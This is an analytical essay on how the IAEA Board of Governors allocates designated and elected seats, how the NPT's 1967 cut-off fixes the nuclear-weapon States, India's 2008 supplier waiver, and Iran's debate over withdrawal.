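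The amendment also needs a list that assigns every member to one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt this list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by ninety per cent of those present and voting. If all 182 members voted in the Conference, nineteen could block the list.

The high threshold was largely a response to the dispute over Israel, which belongs to no area group. In 1998 Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace in the region. The Japanese text had required a two-thirds majority to confirm the list. Slovenia's modification raised this to ninety per cent, and required consensus within any area that a later change to the list would affect. These safeguards made the amendment acceptable to the Arab members in 1999, but have also made it very hard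 to bring into force. No list has appeared. When Mayhew asked governments whether even a draft existed, some replied that it would be too politically sensitive, and others that there were several.

The list would assign an area to every member that belongs to no group and so cannot stand for election. Location alone does not decide membership, since a group may admit a state from outside its region. In 2023, Kazakhstan named 17 members without a group. Several sympathetic governments later suggested areas for them, including Western Europe for Israel and Eastern Europe for Kazakhstan. They also suggested that any area that left an application unanswered should give up one of its elected seats, one time only, to a state without a group. Neither proposal made progress.

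Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country. Uranium helped South Africa and Australia gain lasting seats in 1957, but for three decades Kazakhstan could not be a candidate. The Statute does not expressly prevent the Board from designating a state without a group if it is among the world's ten most advanced, but no such state is on the lists for 2024 or 2025.

Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan nominated itself for the Far East's elected seat, for which the Philippines had expected to be the only candidate. After hurried negotiations, many of them on the floor of the hall, the governments agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless someone objected before the Board met in November. The Philippines won the seat by acclamation, after what *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body* (2025) calls "an intense election campaign".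 Kazakhstan then joined the group.

Kazakhstan did so by threatening to disrupt the election, because requests alone had failed. It gained fairly little. Japan and China already hold designated seats for the Far East, so Kazakhstan cannot qualify for one as the area's leader and would have to rank among the world's ten most advanced members. Otherwise it must wait for the area's one elected seat, or for a seat that the Far East shares with two other areas.

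### A Board for fewer of its members

Since 1973 the agency's membership has grown much faster than its Board. During the Board's 1983 debates, Egypt supplied the membership figures for the first three years below, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Members | Board | Board as share of members | Elected seats | Elected seats as share of members without a designated seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
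| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 10 | 21% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 12 | 19% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 22 | 24% |
| 2026 | 182 | 35 | 19% | 22 | 13% |

Egypt cited its figures to show that a shrinking proportion of members had a seat. This was true of the Board as a whole, but Egypt overlooked the effect of the 1973 enlargement. States without a designated seat had better odds of being on the Board in 1973 than in 1957, because almost all the new seats were elected. Their odds fell later, as 79 more countries joined the agency and the only new seat went to China.

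If the 169 members without a designated seat took equal turns, each would now spend two years on the Board and about thirteen off it. In practice some wait longer, because the twelve members without an area group cannot stand for election, while a few others, such as Argentina or Brazil, hardly wait at all. The 1999 amendment would raise the Board's share of the membership to 24 per cent, well below its share in 1973.

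## Did the 1967 line between nuclear and non-nuclear states hold?

The IAEA Board's designated members have changed a little since 1957, mostly by addition, while the NPT's legal list of five nuclear-weapon States has not changed. But four other countries now have nuclear weapons, and one of them, India, has obtained much of what the treaty reserves for the five.

### The states that came too late

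Since the treaty opened for signature, eight other states have had their own nuclear weapons or Soviet ones that they might have claimed. None of them became a nuclear-weapon State under the treaty. Most of the dates below come from the Arms Control Association's timeline and the list of parties kept by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

| State | Weapons | Position under the NPT |
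|---|---|---|
| India | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| Israel | Able to build a device by about 1967; has never declared one | Never joined |
| North Korea | First tested in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| South Africa | Built six devices, then dismantled them | Joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon State |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Had Soviet weapons on their territory in 1991 | Joined in 1993–94 as non-nuclear-weapon States |

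India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. The label made no legal difference, because the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state covers any nuclear explosive device and the test came seven years after the cutoff. India did not violate the treaty, since it had not joined. The definition affected India mainly by restricting other governments, which could sell it nuclear material for peaceful purposes only under safeguards.

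India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, whose text and debate appear in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). The Council condemned the tests, called on both countries to stop their weapons programmes, and urged them to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions". In paragraph 11 it recalled that, under the treaty, India or Pakistan "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State".

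Paragraph 11 did not change the definition, which already excluded both countries, but it had political value. Its sponsors were Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden, none of which has nuclear weapons, so support was not limited to the Council's five permanent members, which are the five nuclear-weapon States and had an interest in keeping that status to themselves. Slovenia's delegate said that the tests would not bring "the coveted status of a nuclear-weapon State". The American delegate, Bill Richardson, said that granting the status officially would undermine the non-proliferation regime. Governments were still making the argument against rewarding tests that the drafters had made thirty years earlier.

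The Council did much less to enforce its demands. It imposed no sanctions, as Russia's delegate, who thought them unjustified, pointed out. Some members were uneasy about the double standard. Costa Rica's delegate conceded that the Council had not protested against earlier tests, "for reasons of global balance", and Gambia's said it was untenable to have one set of rules for some states and another for the rest. India's foreign ministry called the resolution "coercive and unhelpful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Council Condemns Nuke Tests, Urges Restraint* (1998). Neither India nor Pakistan joined the treaty or gave up its weapons.

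North Korea is the only state that has joined the treaty and later tested a nuclear weapon. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it had to wait only the one remaining day of the old notice period. Article X requires three months' notice to all the parties and the Security Council, and it is far from clear that a government can suspend this period and resume it nearly ten years later. The Arms Control Association considers the legality unresolved, though it takes the UN's and the IAEA's calls for North Korea to return as recognition that the country is outside the treaty.

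North Korea is a non-nuclear-weapon State under the treaty's definition whether or not it is still a party. If it is still a party, it is in breach of Article II, which no longer binds it if it has left. In either case, the 1967 cut-off date keeps it from returning as a nuclear-weapon State.

The parties have nevertheless become less insistent about North Korea. Geo News reported that the last draft at the 2026 Review Conference omitted any concern about the country's nuclear programme and any mention of denuclearising the Korean Peninsula. The draft was not adopted and the omissions give North Korea no status, but they suggest how other states can stop contesting a country's nuclear weapons without recognising it as a nuclear-weapon state.

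Israel has made no claim to nuclear-weapon status, so other governments have not had to reject one, but its position has made treaty negotiations harder for them. In 1995 Arab states objected to extending the treaty while Israel stayed outside it. To win their support, the parties adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Disagreement over how to carry out that resolution contributed to the failure of the 2015 review conference.

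South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and two years later its government admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. Observers saw the dismantling as preparation for the end of apartheid, so the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon State probably does not explain why South Africa disarmed. But the definition meant that South Africa could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon State. Without the 1967 cutoff, it could have tested a device and then asked to join as a nuclear-weapon State.

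The break-up of the Soviet Union tested the definition harder than any of these cases, because the cut-off date did not settle which of the new states inherited nuclear-weapon status. The Soviet Union had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon long before 1967, and it had done much of its testing near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Article IX.3 has no rule for dividing the status when a nuclear-weapon State breaks up. The idea of succession was familiar, since the United States had accepted in 1967 that a federated Europe could inherit British or French status. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine could at least have argued that they were successors too, and accepting that argument would have produced eight nuclear-weapon States without any amendment.

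Diplomacy closed off that argument. On 23 May 1992 the three signed the Lisbon Protocol, committing themselves to join as non-nuclear-weapon States, and Russia alone kept the Soviet Union's place. Belarus joined in July 1993, Kazakhstan in February 1994 and Ukraine on 5 December 1994. That day Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances. Russia broke them when it seized Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine has had strong reason to regret its decision. The number of nuclear-weapon States stayed at five in this case because three governments agreed to give up a possible claim.

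### Why nobody can move the date

India now wants recognition as a nuclear power, which Outlook India says would require the parties to amend the treaty, in particular its 1967 date. Article VIII makes that almost impossible. Once a party proposes an amendment, a third of the parties (64 of 191) must request a conference. At least 96 must then approve the text, and any of the five nuclear-weapon States or any party on the IAEA Board can veto it.

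Up to 34 of the 35 members of the 2025–26 Board could have blocked an amendment to the treaty. India, which held a designated seat, certainly could not, because it had not joined the treaty. Those that could included Germany, Japan, Canada, Brazil, South Africa and Australia, which have all renounced nuclear weapons and keep or regularly regain their places on the Board. They would have little reason to give India the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state after giving up such weapons themselves. The same states would also have to ratify any new definition of a nuclear-weapon state, and their parliaments might refuse even if their diplomats had agreed.

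Another difficulty is that, under the last sentence of Article VIII.2, an amendment takes effect only for the parties that ratify it. If a majority including all the required states accepted India as a nuclear-weapon State, the others could keep the old definition and treat India as a non-nuclear-weapon State. A supplier that had ratified could then sell India uranium without safeguards, while one that had not would still have to require them.

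No new cut-off date would be neutral. A cut-off at the start of 1975 would admit India but not Pakistan, and China, a close partner of Pakistan, would be very unlikely to accept that. A cut-off in 1999 would admit both, and one in 2007 would add North Korea. None of these would admit Israel, which is not known to have tested. Any change would also give other governments reason to expect further changes.

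The Board's membership therefore protects the NPT's list of nuclear-weapon States by adding up to 29 vetoes to those of the five States on it. The NPT gives no similar legal protection to the Board's list of designated members, because amending the IAEA Statute takes two-thirds of the agency's members and no state has a veto as a nuclear-weapon State. But all five hold designated seats, so they are always on the outgoing Board when it names the next designated members, which in practice gives them a role in preserving that list.

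### What India obtained without joining

Other countries penalised India for its 1974 test mainly by restricting nuclear trade. Exporting countries published a list of nuclear items that should be exported only under safeguards, and in 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary association of exporters, issued common guidelines. The group later agreed to supply a non-nuclear-weapon State only if all its nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards. India could not meet this condition while it kept a weapons programme closed to inspectors. RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) describes the result as a 34-year ban.

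On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, issued a joint statement that began to undo the 1967 line. In the text published by the White House (2005), Bush said that "as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", India should have the same benefits and advantages as other such states. He promised to ask Congress to change American law and other governments to adjust international rules. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, voluntarily put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and follow the suppliers' export guidelines.

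India's undertaking on safeguards lets it decide for itself what inspectors may see, as the five nuclear-weapon States do. The American and Indian governments nevertheless avoided calling India a "nuclear-weapon State", the treaty's term. Nicholas Burns, a senior American diplomat, told reporters the next day that "we are not recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state", according to the Arms Control Association. Singh told his parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's strategic weapons programme.

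Commentators with different interests thought India had gained a form of nuclear status anyway. In Pakistan, Farooq, in *Joining the Club*, wrote that the statement gave India "virtual nuclear weapons status". IDSA's *Good Day for India?*, from a defence think tank in New Delhi, described it as the outcome of talks meant to admit India tacitly to "the global nuclear fold". The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American research institute, said it reversed decades of policy and gave India a long-sought seat in the "responsible" nuclear club.

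Bush's promise depended on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, so any member could block an exemption for India. The group met in Vienna in August 2008 and could not agree. It met again from 4 to 6 September and adopted an American proposal, as its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. Members could now export to India's inspected civil programme, although the rest of its nuclear activity remained closed to inspection. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted six governments that had openly opposed the exemption, and it blamed American pressure for their change of mind.

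*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) opens with the members' wish to strengthen the non-proliferation regime and see the NPT implemented as widely as possible. WILPF считed the waiver a violation of the NPT's rules. The dispute depends on how Article III.2 is read, which allows exports to a non-nuclear-weapon State only under "the safeguards required by this Article". If that phrase means safeguards on all of the importing country's peaceful nuclear activities, the waiver breaks the treaty, because India chooses which facilities to declare as civilian. If it means safeguards only on the exported goods, the waiver complies.

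The text leaves room for the looser reading, since only parties have a duty to accept inspections everywhere. But when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also agreed that new supply arrangements should require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exemption plainly departs from that agreement, which was a political commitment rather than a treaty rule. A practical objection is that India had limited uranium of its own, so every tonne it imported for power stations could free a domestic tonne for weapons.

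The following comparison sets India's position since 2008 beside those of states in the treaty.

| | Nuclear-weapon States | India | Non-nuclear-weapon States in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No ban on keeping them | Outside the treaty, so no ban | Banned |
| IAEA safeguards | On what they choose to offer | On the facilities India declares as civilian | On all peaceful nuclear material |
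| Nuclear imports for peaceful use | No safeguards condition in the NPT | For the inspected civil programme | Under safeguards |
| Veto over NPT amendments | Permanent | None | Only while on the IAEA Board |

India thus has most of the practical freedom of the five, though not the title or the veto. Its imports are subject to inspections, which the NPT does not require for the five. The suppliers' permission is also less secure than a right, because members may sell to India but don't have to. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the waiver applies "without prejudice to national positions", does not directly mention future Indian tests, and requires members to inform one another of their transfers. A government that objected to a new test could stop selling to India.

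*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the exemption and said that it recognised India's "status as a state with advanced nuclear technology". The wording suggests that India earned this status through technical capability, because it is close to the IAEA Statute's "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", the test under which India has held a Board seat since 1957. Whether or not anyone borrowed from the Statute, the phrase let Washington honour a nuclear-armed state without calling it a "nuclear-weapon state", the category that the treaty had closed.

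Pakistan tested its weapons in the same month as India but received no exemption, so capability alone does not explain India's. One defensible reason is conduct, since Pakistani suppliers provided uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, while Singh could describe India's record as "impeccable". Another is that Washington wanted India as a partner. Political interests had favoured Pakistan in the 1980s, when the United States ignored its weapons programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. India probably would not have received the exemption without its nuclear capability, but the supplier states were choosing among capable states on political grounds.

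India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules has not led to membership. India applied in 2016, at about the same time as Pakistan. China argued that new members must belong to the NPT, and because the group decides by consensus, India's application was still pending in 2025. India has an interest in joining because a member could block future changes to the rules, including an exemption for Pakistan. The 1967 line therefore still puts India at a disadvantage, as it did during thirty-four years of trade restrictions.

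### Fewer nuclear-armed states than governments feared

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five recognized by the treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is well below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy said in 1963 was possible in the 1970s, though a possibility is only a loose baseline. The Arms Control Association reports that the IAEA considers nearly 30 states capable of developing nuclear weapons, so most capable states have not done so.

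A secret Defense Department estimate of February 1963 predicted that Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany would be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years. Of these, only China, India and Israel built them. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which were not on the list, also built them, but after the period the estimate covered. Wealth and industrial capacity turned out to be poor predictors of which countries would want the bomb.

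Defenders of the NPT can point out that among states that built nuclear weapons after 1967, only North Korea had joined the treaty first. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa all built theirs as non-members. This is some evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but a government that means to build a bomb will often choose not to sign, and that choice must account for some of the correlation.

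The order of events is more informative about the treaty's influence than the totals. Argentina and Brazil jointly declared in the 1980s that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes, so joining the treaty in 1995 and 1998 confirmed a restraint they had already adopted. Canada, Italy, West Germany and Japan had American protection, which gave them a reason to do without their own weapons regardless of the treaty. The treaty is more likely to have influenced Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and ratified early, in January 1970, though cost and domestic opposition also mattered.

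Membership also did not stop every government from seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq ratified in 1969 and ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Libya ratified in 1975 but pursued a weapons programme, which it renounced in 2003. The government in Taiwan ratified in 1970 and still pursued a covert programme until American pressure ended it in the 1980s. Outside powers ended the programmes in Iraq and Taiwan, though the treaty helped by making them unlawful. The failure to detect Iraq's programme earlier led the IAEA to adopt a stronger inspection agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997. The treaty probably did a good deal to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down, but nobody can separate its effect from those of alliances, cost and American pressure with much precision.

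The cut-off date deserves even less of the credit. No known government wanted the bomb for the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state and gave up on learning that the status was closed, though a government deterred early might have left little trace. The date did not deter India from testing in 1974, or India and Pakistan from testing in 1998. Its effect is easier to see in the terms of joining the treaty, since South Africa and the three former Soviet republics could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

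### Iran and the option of leaving

Iran signed the NPT on the day it opened and ratified it in February 1970, as a non-nuclear-weapon State. It is now the party whose future in the treaty is most in doubt. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It has since allowed inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency therefore cannot say what has happened to the nuclear material there. Iran's ambassador says the strikes have made safe access impossible.

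On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the Board did the same in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. Action is unlikely this time because Russia and China opposed the report and can veto any Council resolution. Enforcement against a non-nuclear-weapon State thus depends on the consent of nuclear-weapon States that disagree about the case.

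The attacks also exposed a gap in what the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states receive in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Security Council took note of pledges by the five nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons against them, but those pledges do not cover conventional bombing. At the 2026 Review Conference, Flatoff and Kimball report, Iran and several other governments stressed that two nuclear-armed states had struck the inspected facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Iran's own breaches weaken its complaint, but the bombing may still influence governments deciding whether to renounce nuclear weapons.

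Some Iranian politicians have openly raised leaving the treaty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that a member of parliament announced on 4 October that withdrawal was on the agenda. It also reports that Iranian law permits enrichment to 60 per cent, against the roughly 90 per cent usual for weapons. On 24 October a hardline faction, the Paydari Front, called for withdrawal. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), a hostile account from the Middle East Forum, an American policy group, says the faction objected to the treaty's two classes of states and argued that recent wars had proved that Iran needs a deterrent. The complaint about inequality is the same as India's, but the deterrence argument would remain even if the treaty treated every state alike.

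In November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, added to the pressure by calling for a discussion of withdrawal and defence doctrine. Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's security committee, said that members could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the leadership decided on it, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that the debate continued even though the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the ministry had received no decision to leave and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation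 Treaty*.

If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, Article II would stop binding it three months later. It could then build nuclear weapons without breaking the NPT, though it would face sanctions and very possibly more bombing. The 1967 cut-off date would bar it from ever rejoining as a nuclear-weapon State, but that would matter little to a government that had left to deter an attack.

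## Is it the test of advancement that keeps the list fixed, or who applies it?

The Board's list of designated members has gained three states since 1957 and has permanently lost none of the original ten. One explanation is that the phrase "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" is too vague for a challenger ever to prove that it has overtaken a sitting member. The other is that the sitting members apply the test to themselves, a problem that would remain under a better definition unless someone else applied it. Governments worked on a definition on and off from 1969 to 1997, but they gave much less thought to who should apply it.

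### Attempts to measure "most advanced"

The Board is partly responsible for the vagueness. The official list for 1957 separated the five most advanced members from the five that led their areas. No later list did so, according to Mayhew, and the Board has since reported only names. IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) includes a report in which a consultative group of member states accepted, for the time being, the practice of designating members "in alphabetical order". This order affects only how the names are listed, but it does not show which member ranks tenth, so a state that believes it has passed the tenth most advanced member cannot say which state that is.

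Belgium made the first serious attempt to measure advancement in 1969. It argued that the Board should look at installed nuclear generating capacity and at work on the fuel cycle (making, enriching and reprocessing fuel) instead of advancement in general. It proposed three categories of seat, one for each of these and one for "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". The third category would have brought back most of the vagueness that the first two removed. The second would have suited Belgium very well, since it had few reactors but hosted a European reprocessing plant at Mol, and it stood to lose its turns in the seats for uranium producers.

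IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1982) records Sweden's governor, Tham, telling the Board in February 1982 that his country's progress in nuclear energy entitled it to a designated seat. He wanted the Board to apply the article "as it stood, not in accordance with tradition". Sweden had a strong case, with several times the reactor capacity of Italy, which had entered the list in 1973. Nobody answered the claim in that debate, and nothing in Article VI obliged the Board to do so. Requests for more elected seats at least led to working groups and annual resolutions.

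Four months later Spain offered a formula that would have left the Board almost no discretion. The Board would designate the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity in each area at the end of the previous year, using figures the agency had verified. An area's maximum number of seats would be its number of members divided by a factor of at least four, rounded to the nearest whole number with halves rounded up, plus one. Western Europe had about 23 members, so a factor of four would have given it a maximum of seven seats. Spain estimated that 20 states would qualify in 1983 and 23 in 1987, against 12 designated members at the time.

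Spain's formula is the only one of these proposals that could have changed the list every year without an argument. But it relied on a single number, which ignored uranium mining. No African country had a working nuclear power station in 1982, so on a strict reading Africa would have had no designated member until South Africa's station opened in 1984. Spain itself would have qualified, while Italy, which had fewer working reactors, very probably would not. Spain also kept the contest fairly mild by proposing a much longer list, and later proposals also lengthened it. In 1995 a group of states calling itself the Sherry Group asked for fifteen extra designated members, then reduced the request to nine. A longer list makes the measure matter less, because fewer sitting members are close enough to the bottom to lose their places.

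The informal working group of 1988 looked at six ways of sharing out seats between areas: by number of member states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of source materials, and financial contribution to the agency. It concluded that these models demonstrated "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the criterion. Only three of the six measure nuclear technology. The others measure size or money, so it is unsurprising that they gave different results. The group's conclusion is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns the ideal composition of the whole Board, which is harder to decide than which ten states have the most advanced nuclear industries, and it does not address combinations of factors. The General Conference responded by asking the Board to set up the working group again, "with no financial implications", as recorded in IAEA's *Revision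 of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988).

In 1995 Belgium gave the consultative group an existing scheme for combining factors. Three assessors, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, had drawn it up in 1989, adapting a 1977 assessment by Goldschmidt, Haefele and Marshall. Each country would receive a mark from one to seven on each of seven items, and the assessors would multiply each mark by a weight. The last column below is calculated from the weights.

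| Item | Weight | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy production and industrial capability | 7 | 49 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 49 |
| Nuclear safety and radiation protection | 5 | 35 |
| Nuclear research | 5 | 35 |
| Contribution to international collaboration | 3 | 21 |
| Other applications, such as medicine and agriculture | 3 | 21 |
| Production of natural uranium | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 217 |

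The founders' text had given special mention to uranium mining, which had qualified South Africa for the first Board. Three decades later, these assessors allotted it at most 7 of 217 points.

The scheme is sensible, but small changes in the weights can reverse its results. Suppose that country A earns 7 for power production and 3 for the fuel cycle, that country B earns 3 and 6, and that they tie on everything else. With both weights at 7, A leads by 70 points to 63. If the weight for power production falls to 5, B leads by 57 to 56. No physical fact determines which weight is right. The guidelines partly allowed for this by advising that minor differences in total marks were not significant and that such countries were essentially equal. That advice is reasonable, but it leaves the scheme without an answer in the close cases, where the Board most needs one. Taking turns, as Belgium and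 the Netherlands very probably do, is a natural way to handle a tie.

The scheme also shows that the test has sometimes had substance. The 1989 assessors made allowance for suggestions from "countries competing for designation", so there were real contests that someone thought worth scoring. The 1977 assessors were almost certainly three eminent nuclear scientists, Bertrand Goldschmidt of France, Wolf Häfele of West Germany and Walter Marshall of Britain. If so, all three came from states that already had designated seats.

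The Philippines submitted a different list of criteria in 1995, written by Carlito Aleta, the director of its nuclear research institute. He argued that the ability to make and deliver nuclear weapons should not count, since the agency deals with peaceful uses. Several of his indicators were relative, such as research spending as a share of national income and nuclear workers per million people, which would have helped small countries. He also proposed that a country should not count as advanced if it did not comply with international agreements. The Philippine governor added that only members of the NPT or a comparable regime should sit on the Board, which would have excluded India, a designated member since 1957. Aleta's compliance condition would also have given the European Union a legal basis for its later objections to Russia.

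A group of experts then spent nearly two years on the question, and IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces their list. It has several dozen indicators under seven headings, from reactors to safeguards. The experts marked each indicator as quantifiable, answerable with a yes or no or some other grade, or difficult to measure in its current form. They rated only two as difficult to measure, a state's commitment to promoting peaceful uses and its commitment to universal nuclear disarmament. They disagreed over whether safeguards and payments to the agency belonged on the list.

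Measurement had therefore become a fairly small problem. The experts broadly agreed on what to count but could not agree on the weights, and the Board's chairman thought it might be impossible to settle them. Some of the indicators ranked countries very differently. The United States leads on total generating capacity, for example, but on capacity per head France, Finland and Sweden are ahead of it, and China and India drop far down the ranking. Every delegation could work out in advance which weights favoured its own country, so in arguing over weights they were really arguing over who would get seats.

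The chairman's 1997 package would have turned the list into unweighted guidelines and abolished the separate category for the world's most advanced members. Each area would have had a fixed number of designated seats, and the Board would only have had to compare members within the same area. This system would have been much easier to apply, but a rising region could no longer have taken seats from a declining one. The General Conference did not adopt the package, and the guidelines went no further.

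### What two simple rankings would change

A rough calculation shows how much the vague wording protects the present members. The table ranks fifteen states by the capacity of their power reactors in about 2025, and fifteen by uranium output in about 2024. The figures are approximate, so some neighbouring places could easily be reversed. States in italics had no designated seat in 2025–26. Japan's figure excludes reactors that had not restarted since the Fukushima accident.

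| Place | Reactor capacity (gigawatts) | Uranium output (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 97 | *Kazakhstan*, 23,000 |
| 2 | France, 63 | Canada, 14,000 |
| 3 | China, just under 60 | *Namibia*, 7,000 |
| 4 | Russia, 27 | Australia, 5,000 |
| 5 | *South Korea*, 26 | *Uzbekistan*, 4,000 |
| 6 | Japan, 13 | Russia, 3,000 |
| 7 | *Ukraine*, 13 | China, under 2,000 |
| 8 | Canada, 13 | *Niger*, 1,000 |
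| 9 | India, 8 | India, about 500 |
| 10 | *Spain*, 7 | South Africa, a few hundred at most |
| 11 | *Sweden*, 7 | *Ukraine*, a few hundred at most |
| 12 | United Kingdom, 6 | United States, a few hundred at most |
| 13 | *United Arab Emirates*, 5 | *Pakistan*, very little |
| 14 | *Finland*, 4 | Brazil, very little |
| 15 | *Czech Republic*, 4 | *Iran*, very little |

Applying Article VI.A.1 to the first ranking gives ten states from five areas, plus one from each of the other three, for a total of thirteen, the same as now. Brazil leads Latin America with slightly more capacity than Argentina and Mexico, and South Africa has Africa's only working power station. No member in South East Asia and the Pacific has a power reactor, so this measure does not separate Australia from Indonesia. Nine of the present members would certainly keep their seats, and Australia might. Britain, Germany and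 the Netherlands would lose theirs to South Korea, Ukraine and Spain, although Sweden ranks so close to Spain that an upgrade to one reactor could reverse their order.

Ranking states by uranium output would put Kazakhstan first and produce a Board much less like the present one. At most seven of the thirteen present designated members could keep their seats, and France, Germany and Japan would lose theirs. Western Europe would still be entitled to one designated member, but its states mine almost no uranium, so the ranking would barely distinguish between them. The Statute says only that advancement includes the production of source materials, so it would be unreasonable to use this ranking alone, but it does show how little weight the Board must now be giving to mining.

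Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the three countries that lose on reactor capacity, jointly founded Urenco, one of the world's largest uranium enrichment companies, and each has one of its plants. Enrichment is difficult and politically sensitive, and a scheme that gave the fuel cycle as much weight as electricity, as the 1989 one did, might well return all three to the list. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, so it would have to rely heavily on its enrichment plant and its research. But South Korea designs, builds and exports entire power stations, which the 1989 scheme also rewards under its first item. It is hard to find a plausible set of weights that puts South Korea below all four of the Western European members.

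The wording of the test gives the Board real latitude over about three or four seats. The countries in the other nine or ten would pass almost any sensible test, because they either have large nuclear industries or lead areas where nuclear technology is scarce. The list is stable in good part because nuclear industries take decades to build and the early leaders mostly kept theirs, rather than because of the test or who applies it.

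Governments knew about the exceptions by 1995. One plan before the consultative group would have raised the number of places for the world's most advanced members from ten to twelve and added one more designated seat for five areas to share. Informally, the two extra places for advanced members were understood to be for South Korea and Ukraine, the two countries from outside Western Europe that the reactor ranking adds. Five delegations supported the plan. There is no record of anyone suggesting that South Korea and Ukraine replace two sitting members, although the Statute already allowed it. Sixteen of the 48 delegations at the meeting opposed any change in the size of the Board.

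### The judges on the Board

The simplest version of the second explanation is that designated members vote to keep one another. This fits the years before 1973, when they held a majority, but fits later years poorly, because thirteen of 35 votes are not enough to pass a decision. If the other 22 members had wanted South Korea on the list, they could have put it there, just as the Board's majority replaced South Africa with Egypt in 1977. This version doesn't explain why the elected members go along with the list.

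The Board's chairman gave part of the answer in June 1982, after consulting nearly every governor about the Board's composition. He reported that even delegations that wanted a change could live with the existing arrangement, and that many preferred it to a search for an alternative that might get out of hand. He was speaking mainly about elected seats, but the reasoning applies at least as well to designated ones. A governor who challenges the Netherlands on behalf of South Korea makes an enemy in Western Europe and gains nothing for his own country unless it is next in line. Most elected members have no chance of ranking among the top ten. They also depend on arrangements within their own area groups for their next turn, so they have little reason to encourage outsiders to examine how areas share out seats.

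This makes the two explanations hard to separate. Because the test is vague, no challenger can show it has been wronged. Most governments on the Board gain nothing from a contest, so the Board does not want to make the test clearer. Looking at a similar test applied by a different body would help show which explanation matters more.

### The labour organisation and India's claim

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, is the closest parallel. The peace treaty of 1919 that created it gave eight of the twelve government seats on its Governing Body to the members "of chief industrial importance". The treaty left this phrase undefined, as "most advanced" would be in 1957, but sent any dispute about it to the Council of the League of Nations, a separate body.

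The first list included Switzerland and kept a place for the United States, which then did not join. India protested and took its case to the League Council in 1920. The organisers had used some relative measures, which favoured a small, highly industrial country over a large, mostly agricultural one. India based its case on the total size of its industrial workforce and railways. In September 1922 the Council announced a new list, on which India and Canada replaced Switzerland and the United States. India has had a seat on the Governing Body ever since.

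This is the clearest case of a state taking a place under a capability test by arguing that it met the test better than a state already on the list. The test's wording had not changed. Unlike Sweden in 1982, India could complain to a body that had to give an answer.

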